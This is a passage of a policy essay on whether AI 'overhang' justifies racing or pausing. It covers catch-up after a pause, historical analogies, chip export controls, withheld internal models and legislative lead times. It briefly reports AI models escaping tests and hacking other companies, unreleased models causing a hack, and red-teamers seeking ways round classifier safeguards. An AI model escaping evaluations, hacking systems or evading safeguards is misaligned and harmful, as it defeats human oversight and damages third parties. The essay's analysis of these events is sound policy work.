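- Researchers don't use the extra time with better systems to find further improvements.
- The overhang is not the only thing holding back AGI.

The commenter illustrated this with a magic button. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in 20 years. Pressing the button delivers ten years of progress at once, then stops all progress for ten years, after which research continues exactly as it would have without the button. People get ten years to study much better systems, and AGI still arrives on the same date. At the other extreme, if closing an overhang is the only step left before AGI, closing it means building AGI.

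The conditions about investors and researchers probably don't hold in real cases, because better AI attracts money and helps with research. Closing an overhang then brings AGI forward and leaves less early time. The commenter thought the benefit would usually be much smaller than this loss. Shah complained that the commenter had asserted this without arguing for it, and neither estimated the size of a real overhang.

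The danger also depends on how quickly developers could use up the overhang. Christiano thought that failing to think of chain-of-thought prompting was a particularly bad reason for slow progress, since people would fix it very quickly later. Leaving an overhang unused does less harm if it would take years to use up, because progress would still be gradual once developers turned to it. An overhang they could use up in a week is more dangerous, especially if they do so just as AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe.

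### How much progress returns after a three-year pause

Suppose governments stop developers from training larger models for three years, and only the price of computing improves in that time. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it rises by a factor of 2^(3/2.5), or about 2.3, during the pause. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, as Davidson estimated, that gain would otherwise have taken about 0.6 years, so the pause delays developers by about 2.4 years instead of three.

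The answer doesn't depend much on the normal growth rate. About half a year would return if training compute normally grew fivefold a year, and about nine months if it grew threefold. Both figures are small because cheaper chips usually account for only a fifth of the growth, measured in doublings. The rest comes from buying more chips and using them for longer.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 LessWrong post, expected a far larger gain. The commenter imagined three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards during the three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power. At fourfold growth a year, that would make up for all three years. But the estimate for each generation came from comparing the 3090 with the 4090, which came out about two years apart. At that pace, the gain over three years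 is 8-fold, which makes up for one and a half years.

The same commenter expected algorithms to improve another 64-fold during the pause and the largest budgets to grow 8-fold, for a total jump of about 32,000-fold. But the commenter also estimated that without a pause, budgets would have grown 27-fold, for a total of about 110,000-fold. On these figures, a three-year pause would delay progress by about four months, because the jump afterward would make up the other two years and eight months. The jump is so large mostly because the commenter thought AI was already moving fast and assumed that a pause would stop almost nothing except the training runs.

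#### When the returned progress arrives

In the invented example, suppose the pause on the gradual path begins in year 7.9, just before the first dangerous system would have arrived. That system then arrives in year 10.9, as soon as the pause ends. The returned progress comes all at once, so it shortens late time, the time between that system and AGI.

| Gain in computing per dollar during the pause (invented illustration) | Progress returned | AGI | Late time | Break-even *w* |
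|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 years | year 14.0 | 3.1 years | none |
| 2.3-fold | 0.6 years | year 13.4 | 2.5 years | 5 |
| 8-fold | 1.5 years | year 12.5 | 1.6 years | 2 |
| 64-fold | 3 years | year 11.0 | 0.1 years | 1 |

As before, *w* is the value of a late year relative to an early one. With a 2.3-fold gain, the pause adds three early years and removes 0.6 late ones, so it helps if *w* is below 5. With a 64-fold gain, it adds one early year for each late year it removes, so it does harm if *w* is above 1.

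This is close to the worst possible time to pause. If the pause came in year 3, developers would use up the overhang long before the first dangerous system, and late time would still last 3.1 years. If it came just after that system, the three years of the pause would count as late time, and even a 64-fold gain would leave late time no shorter than before. Governments are unlikely to know exactly when the first dangerous system will arrive, so they cannot be sure of avoiding this timing.

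### What else a pause would slow down

The calculation assumes that chips keep improving at their usual rate. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes this. If companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to pay for new chip designs, factories, research and supporting software, and fewer people enter the field. Several of these take years to rebuild, often in sequence. After the pause, a lack of trained engineers or suitable data centres could hold developers back even if chips were cheap.

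The post also discusses how quickly developers could use up an overhang. People who worry most about losing late time often expect only a couple of years of it. A pause would substantially shorten that time only if developers then caught up within months, which the post calls unlikely.

Commenters gave good reasons to doubt that investment would fall much. Nvidia made graphics cards for games before it made AI chips, and companies would still need chips to run the models they already had. One commenter thought a pause would deter people from joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue. Another thought a ban on only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because research on algorithms would continue. They also expected new companies to use the pause to catch up with the leaders.

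The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on what it limits. If governments limit only the largest training runs, developers could later recover much of the lost progress. If governments also limit chip production, developers could recover much less, because they would have fewer new chips to use. One commenter preferred to target factories for this reason, arguing that developers could make up for lost time in software much faster than for a five-year delay to a large factory.

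Stein-Perlman adds that some progress depends on experience, which developers can't build up during a pause. A very large training run goes better if the same company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause also interrupts research feedback, which is another reason to expect that developers won't fully catch up.

### Limits that last

A large overhang does no harm if nobody ever gets to use it. Stein-Perlman points out that if a limit on training is stable and companies can't evade it, it doesn't matter what they would do without it. The danger is a limit that ends suddenly, which could happen if a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it because it is alarmed by a rival country's progress.

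The overhang makes a fixed limit harder to enforce. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $60 million in ten years. Far more companies and governments could then afford to break the limit, and inspectors would have many more data centres to watch. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers safety audits of training runs, or a limit that rises gradually, to a fixed limit that ends on some date. A rising limit lets developers use up the overhang in small steps, so governments can slow AI down without causing a large jump later.

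### Yudkowsky and Soares on racing to avoid an overhang

Yudkowsky and Soares call hurrying to avoid an overhang suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Building more AI systems as early as possible does not solve that problem, they argue in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book on AI risk.

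They also doubt that using all the available chips would keep progress gradual. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, so AI could become vastly more efficient. Suppose the first AI smarter than people needs a large share of the world's chips. It might soon find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand such systems run, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. There would still have been a huge overhang of undiscovered methods, even with every chip in use.

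If training uses most of the chips, those chips become free to run copies of the model as soon as training ends. This would happen after any large training run, early or late, so hurrying doesn't prevent it.

The comparison with the human brain shows that better methods probably exist, but not how quickly an AI could find them. If finding them took years of experiments, takeoff could still be gradual, and having used up the spare chips beforehand would help. But a company that hurries is certain to lose time early on, and it gains time later only if chips turn out to be the main limit on takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares also think Altman's rush to build more computing hardware showed that his argument was an excuse. Whatever his motives, building more chips would weaken the one limit his argument relied on.

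## Evidence on whether delayed progress catches up

People who want to hurry AI development, and many who oppose a pause, expect AI to jump forward after any delay. Wars, bans and shortages have delayed other technologies, so we can check whether those technologies jumped forward afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such cases and found no good examples.

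### The search through other technologies

The researcher took several hundred graphs from two sources. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and how much of it people produced. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress added 21 case studies.

The researcher looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. A case counted as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, caused the pause and if better inputs drove the recovery. The researcher also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

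The land speed record came closest to catching up. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it did not rise significantly until 1963. Over the next two years it rose from about 400 to about 600 miles an hour, but it did not quite return to its 1920 to 1940 trend before stalling again.

The Second World War caused the pause by diverting industry to more urgent work, but it also sped up development of the jet engine, which later ended the pause. At first only armed forces had jet engines, and private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the land speed record in 1963.

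The record hardly improved for 24 years and then improved a great deal in two, which is roughly what people fear from an AI pause. But few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. AI Impacts suggests that if the record had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made progress smoother. AI companies have far more money and motive, but a ban would stop them from using better chips until it ended.

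The graph for optical cables looked most like overhang, but the cause was technical. Each new generation of cable usually required one major change, while the fourth required three at once, so it came late and brought a bigger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast as designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

The bans were less informative. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while producers elsewhere kept improving their methods. The researcher found no comparable costs from before and after Prohibition, but did find that people drank less after it than before. Biologists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the pause with strict guidelines in 1975. Rules today are still stricter than before the pause, so the field never had the sudden, complete lifting of restrictions that an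 overhang requires.

#### How much the search can tell us

Most technologies never had a pause imposed from outside, and AI Impacts does not say how many such pauses its several hundred graphs include. The graphs are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many of them show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which is some evidence against the idea that progress automatically catches up after a delay.

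A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up when that research stops. AI progress may instead be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. On this view, AI is more like the land speed record than like the hundreds of technologies that showed no overhang.

Another commenter proposed the US Navy as a missing example. Treaties limited warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and the navy then built 27 large aircraft carriers during the Second World War, having started with seven. The researcher found no data on navies accurate to within a factor of two. A third commenter pointed out that the navy built so many carriers because of the war. A government might also end an AI pause because of a war or an arms race, and spending could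 then surge just as developers started using better chips.

### Whether a large advance slows later progress

Christiano's claim that faster progress now leads to slower progress later can also be checked against history. An AI Impacts researcher made a preliminary, unpublished attempt at this in a 2023 reply to him, comparing two simple models.

In the first model, each technology has an underlying trend that depends only on the date. If someone makes a discovery that puts it a year ahead, progress slows until the trend catches up. In the second model, advances come at random times and in random sizes, with no underlying trend, so a technology that gets a year ahead stays a year ahead.

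The researcher's data on AI and other technologies fitted the second model better. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. If delays work the same way, a technology that loses a year stays a year behind.

The researcher called this work "super preliminary". The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the statistics were not rigorous. Most of the technologies were improving at a steady exponential rate, so the result may not apply to a technology nearing its limits. The researcher's best guess was a third, untested model, in which researchers gradually use up a limited stock of discoveries.

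Christiano guessed that about half of an early gain disappears later, and a dataset like this could easily miss an effect of that size. A lucky discovery is also not the exact opposite of a ban, since chips and money may pile up during a ban. The check is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that progress always catches up after a delay.

### Three jumps in AI

AI development has never paused for long, but developers have sometimes been slow to use what they already had. Chain-of-thought prompting, ChatGPT and reasoning models each produced a different kind of jump.

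Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest case of overhang, since it needed no new models. In 2022 Google researchers found that it raised their PaLM model's score on a set of school maths problems from 18% to 57%. According to Conjecture, a few people had already known the technique for years. The gain is hard to convert into months of normal progress, because it was largest on problems that take several steps and Epoch AI's trend for leading models starts only in 2023.

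ChatGPT, released in November 2022, relied on training from people's ratings of answers. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that OpenAI had already used that method in InstructGPT earlier the same year. The bigger jump was in investment. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. At the later rate, 2023's growth would have taken almost two years. Some of the surge came from Nvidia's new H100 chip, but investors had also been underestimating AI and corrected this within months.

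#### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct results. By then, chain-of-thought prompting had been widely known for more than two and a half years.

Epoch AI fits separate trends to the best reasoning and non-reasoning models on its Capabilities Index. In September 2024, the reasoning trend stood at about 137 points and the non-reasoning trend at just under 133. Non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the jump equaled about nine months of progress at that rate.

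After the initial jump from reasoning models, the best models gained about 14 points a year, faster than before. If reasoning models had only released an overhang, progress should have returned to its old pace. By June 2026 the trend was about 18 points above where the old one would have been, equal to nearly three years of progress at the old pace. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of those 18 points.

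The faster progress may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all weighted towards maths and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, which tests machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

The change is also hard to date. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, while METR's time horizons suggested October. If April is right, something other than reasoning models started the acceleration. Developers were changing several things at once, including how much computation a model used to answer each question.

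One comment on the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes a pattern closer to overhang. Measured by tasks that models complete 80% of the time, progress seems to stagnate after GPT-4, speed up as developers expand training by trial and error, and return to its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3. The commenter's explanation is that this kind of training initially used so little computing power that developers could multiply the amount quickly with chips they already had, until it took up too large a share of their total computing power.

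So reasoning models probably released some overhang, in both methods and chips. The release came partly as a jump and partly as a long stretch of faster progress, though much of the later gain may have come from new research and spending. A government watching for overhang should not expect a single jump followed by a return to the earlier pace.

### Chinese developers under chip export controls

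The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions test what happens when developers can continue their research but cannot buy as much computing power as they want.

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Customs records and production data suggest that since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

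The computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If computing power alone set the pace of progress, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would be about 15 months behind. The actual lag has averaged only 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, by Epoch AI's measure.

The lag has not grown steadily either. In December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 scored slightly below what OpenAI's o3 had scored seven and a half months earlier. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the score GPT-5.4 Pro had reached a little over four months earlier. On cybersecurity tests, the best model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

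Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes it as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. A small percentage gap can still represent months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, four months of progress is about 3% of the leading models' mid-2026 score of about 160.

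#### Why the lag is hard to interpret

Chinese developers can learn from American models while they build their own. One way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing this on an "industrial" scale, and says that one of them, MiniMax, collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that critics respond that distillation is a standard part of AI development.

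Even without distillation, followers can skip many failed experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent only 9.6% of its 2024 research computing budget on the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. A company that already knows what works could do much less of this work. Final training took a larger share at MiniMax (22.6%), which fits that explanation, but the share at Z.ai (12.3%) was too close to OpenAI's to support it much.

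Smugglers also bring chips into China despite the controls, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent computing power abroad legally. The 10% figure therefore probably understates how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

For these reasons, the short lag does not show that computing power matters little. It does suggest that if one country paused while others continued, its developers could copy much of what they had missed once they resumed. This would not work after a worldwide pause, because there would be no leader to copy.

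Export controls also differ from a pause in that they limit chips but let training continue. Suddenly lifting the controls would be a better test of overhang. If Chinese developers then closed the gap within months, this would suggest they had accumulated good methods and lacked only the chips to use them.

### What a pause would build up now

In late 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. The size of the largest single data centre had been doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

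Frontier training uses only a small part of all this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The world had roughly 16 million in operation, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If all five did the same, and also spent a tenth of their research computing on final training runs, the world's AI computing divided up roughly like this:

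| Use at the end of 2025 | Rough share of the world's AI computing |
|---|---|
| Everyone outside the five developers | 62% |
| Serving the five developers' users | 19% |
| Experiments and other research at the five | 17% |
| Final training runs at the five | 2% |

The shares are approximate, since they assume that OpenAI's rivals behave as it does and combine figures from different years. But they are relevant to AI Impacts' argument that chips would improve more slowly during a pause because AI developers are major customers. If a pause stopped only the final training runs, about 98% of current use could continue. AI would in this respect resemble the land speed record, since racing cars were never an important market for jet engines.

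Investors might still buy fewer chips, because a pause would delay the better models that much of their investment depends on. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a pause, and training runs afterwards used the same share of it as before, they would make up for some of the lost progress. Assuming that training computing normally grows fivefold a year, they would make up for nearly seven months after a one-year pause and about 1.7 years after a three-year pause. Cheaper chips alone would make up for only about half a year after a three-year pause, as calculated earlier, so most of the catch-up would come from people continuing to buy chips.

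Few of those chips would be idle. Supply was tight in 2026, and the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May. But chips can move quickly from one company to another. Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. After a pause, a developer with enough money could do the same on a larger scale.

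That option may shrink as the leading companies' share of computing power grows. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would have about 80% of the total. After that, they could expand only about as fast as factories make new chips. A pause at that point would leave them few chips to take over from others, while an early pause would leave them many more.

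### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Companies can also make smooth progress look sudden by withholding their best models. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It says many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

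Unreleased models had already shown some of this power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face hack, so a model can cause harm outside the company that built it before its public release.

In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, its best released model. Its staff used both heavily for coding and generating data, and it had no plans to release Model 2, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Within the company, Model 2 was therefore another step in a series, and it could already help develop the next model.

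Suppose a hypothetical company's best model gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, but the company releases nothing for 18 months. The public would then see a single jump of 21 points between releases. That is about the difference between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, but the public saw many models between those two.

Holding models back can also distort outside estimates of AI progress. According to a summary by Globaia, METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 and found a faster trend than the one in Anthropic's published safety document, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR thought the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

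Halting releases differs from pausing development because the company can keep improving its models and using them for research, while schools, businesses and most safety researchers still have the old ones. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. If a company later releases an internal model, or someone steals it, everyone else has to adapt to several steps of progress at once.

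## Setting lead times against the first dangerous systems

A government that accepts the argument has to decide when to start each measure. That depends on how long the measure takes and when it has to be ready, which is before the first dangerous system arrives. A law that takes effect just before AGI is too late if people could have used AI to cause a catastrophe three years earlier.

Suppose a law takes five years to pass and 18 months to take effect, for a total of 6.5 years. In the invented example, with *g* at 0.1, the first dangerous system arrives in year 7.9 on the gradual path, so legislators have to start by year 1.4. If they count back from AGI instead and start in year 4.5, the law will take effect only when AGI arrives, 3.1 years after the first dangerous system. On the sudden path, they can wait until year 13.5.

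| Path (invented illustration) | Research feedback, *g* | Latest start, counting from first dangerous system | Latest start, counting from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | none | year 13.5 | year 13.5 |
| Gradual | 0 | year 5.5 | year 13.5 |
| Gradual | 0.02 | year 4.3 | year 10.3 |
| Gradual | 0.1 | year 1.4 | year 4.5 |
| Gradual | 0.4 | 2.1 years ago | 1.0 years ago |

In the last row, a law begun today would take effect a year after AGI, so the government would need something faster than ordinary legislation.

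Legislators don't know which row applies. If they start in year 1.4 and the path turns out to be sudden, they get their law twelve years before they need it, and its rules may describe systems that nobody builds any more. They can amend an outdated law, but if they start in year 13.5 and the path turns out to be gradual, the law arrives nine years after AGI. Starting early is also less of a problem if the law sets up a regulator that can rewrite the technical rules instead of fixing them in the statute.

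### Hacking before AGI

This way of planning matters only if dangerous abilities come well before AGI, as they arguably have in hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

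Some security specialists thought governments overreacted. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about how the model's abilities would translate to real attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports part of each view. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was also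 paying for up to $100 million of searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that several AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and then restored it.

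Whether Mythos Preview counts as a first dangerous system depends on what it could have done without restrictions, which nobody has tested in the real world. The AI hacks of 2026 fell well short of a catastrophe. But a leading company judged a general-purpose model too dangerous to release while AI was still far from doing all cognitive work, which is good evidence against the view that dangerous AI and AGI will arrive at nearly the same time. We still can't say how close to AGI the danger starts, since nobody knows how much research remains.

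A security team that had extended the earlier trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026, seven months after one arrived in April. In the invented example, legislators who want to allow for a model arriving that early have to start by year 0.8 instead of year 1.4, or by year 0.3 to allow for the top of Epoch AI's interval.

There was warning before the jump. The AI Security Institute had tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But the warning was vague until late. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip points out that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, but by its 2026 edition could describe real cases, such as state-backed groups using AI for partly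 autonomous attacks. Anyone who waited for those cases had very little time to prepare before Mythos Preview.

### Two thresholds in biology

The evidence in biology is more mixed. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

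By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

The trial used models from more than a year before Opus 5.5, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It also studied beginners, while one of Anthropic's concerns in June 2026 was well-resourced groups doing highly risky research. The other was that models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic had asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

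Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, so Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. This precaution doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon with Fable 5's help, and the trial gives some reason to think that a beginner with a 2025 model could not.

A government therefore faces several deadlines. Defences against AI hacking were already needed by 2026. Defences against new biological weapons may not be needed until later, though nobody knows how much later. Vaccine factories and systems for detecting outbreaks take years to build, so the fact that the danger hasn't arrived yet is a poor reason to delay starting on them.

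### How long the EU and Congress take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its obligations start in stages, and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | February 2025 | 3.8 years |
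| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 years |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 6.6 years |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2028 | 7.3 years |

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take almost exactly as long as the law in the invented example, though the EU spent less of that time passing the law and more bringing it into effect. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, and as recently as 2025 the European Parliament's research service expected the whole Act to be effective by 2027 (EPRS, 2025). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that companies worried about the August date because there were too few technical standards and guidelines to follow.

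The EU took about eight months to postpone rules that had taken it more than three years to pass. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and the law firm Cooley says it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The rules for general-purpose models, which bear most directly on systems like Mythos Preview, fared better. They began to apply eight months before Anthropic announced that model, because the EU had started legislating in 2021, when few people expected such a model by 2026.

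The United States has started much later. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast companies make their models more capable.

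Hashim and colleagues think that the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and that its biggest problem is time. The government could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, nearly three years after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Even passage by July 2027 would be quick. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

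### How long companies take

A company can act faster because it doesn't need a legislature's agreement. Anthropic published its first safety framework, a policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs, in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Their first major revisions still came about thirteen months later at Anthropic, sixteen at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind. Going by the trend before Mythos Preview, AI's hacking ability would have changed a great deal between one version of a framework and the next.

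Companies can adopt safety measures quickly, but they can also drop them quickly. In February 2026, two months before it restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that critics who signed a statement against the company in November accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". A law takes longer to pass but is harder to abandon when a competitor catches up.

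### Does visible danger shorten the wait?

The obvious reply is that people will move much faster than this once they can see the danger. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks people in the AI industry underestimate how quickly Congress can act. Hashim and colleagues agree that it can act quickly when it wants to, though they expect states to be more promising. The events of 2026 are a first test of how quickly people respond to a visible danger.

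Companies moved fast. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before releasing it, and two months later had safeguards it considered good enough for a general release. But it built them by extending filters it already ran on earlier models, and accepted that they would block many harmless requests. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way round the safeguards, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Two months is therefore how long Anthropic took to extend existing safeguards, and building them from nothing would have taken longer.

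The White House also reacted quickly. Insurance Journal reported that by early May, a month after the announcement, it was weighing rules on the release of new models. It did not unveil a Super Intelligence Force until October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. That body then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline falls almost nine months after Mythos Preview, which is slow for an emergency but very fast for a government. An order from the executive is easier to reverse than a law.

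Members of Congress have responded to visible danger with bills, but none has become law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Representative Sara Jacobs' office, two sponsors of the SAFE AI Act explain what prompted it. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies, and Don Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. The sponsors published an outline in November, within months of the summer's hacks, and a draft about two weeks later.

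The same hacks had much less effect on the legislative calendar. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that half of Congress was away in early September, with new incidents in the news. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to start again.

It is harder to say what prompted the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its first version on 4 June, two months after Mythos Preview, but legislators could easily have begun work on it before Mythos Preview.

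California offers the best evidence against waiting for an incident. In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded a bill, SB 53, to make the largest AI companies disclose more about safety. The changes drew on advice from an expert group convened by the governor, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Wiener's office. The governor signed the bill that September, more than six months before Mythos Preview. So one of the fastest laws on frontier AI came from expert advice, without a disaster to prompt it. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

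California may soon provide a better test of how quickly a government acts when alarmed. In November 2026, a report for its governor recommended emergency shutdown powers and the authority to limit how much AI automates its own development. The incoming governor promised to start work on this with the legislature in January.

The EU passed its postponement in the months after Mythos Preview, so danger does not speed up every law. The delayed rules mostly cover uses such as hiring and lending, so a model's hacking ability was not a strong reason to keep the original date. Even with greater alarm, the missing technical standards would not have been finished by August.

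Visible danger seems to shorten the time people take to decide far more than the time they take to carry out the decision. Suppose it cuts the time needed to pass the law in the invented example from five years to six months, but the law still needs eighteen months to take effect. If legislators start when the first dangerous system appears in year 7.9, the law applies from year 9.9, two years after that system appeared and a year before AGI.

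To be on time, they would have to start by year 5.9, when researchers have done 8 of the 12 units of work that lead to the first dangerous system. The reply therefore works only if much weaker systems are already frightening enough to get a law passed in six months. Those systems may have the opposite effect, because each new model that causes no disaster can make people more relaxed about the next one.

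The forecaster Nate Silver expects opinion to shift very rapidly after one major AI disruption to something like banking or aviation. He may well be right, but a government that relies on that shift has to hope that the first major disruption is survivable.

### What to start now and what can wait

Some slow work isn't worth starting if time is very short. Forethought gives the example of outreach to secondary-school and university students, which is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035. But it also warns that delaying some of the work suited to longer timelines has drawbacks. The work to start early is work that takes years but could still finish before the first dangerous systems arrive, or soon enough afterwards to help.

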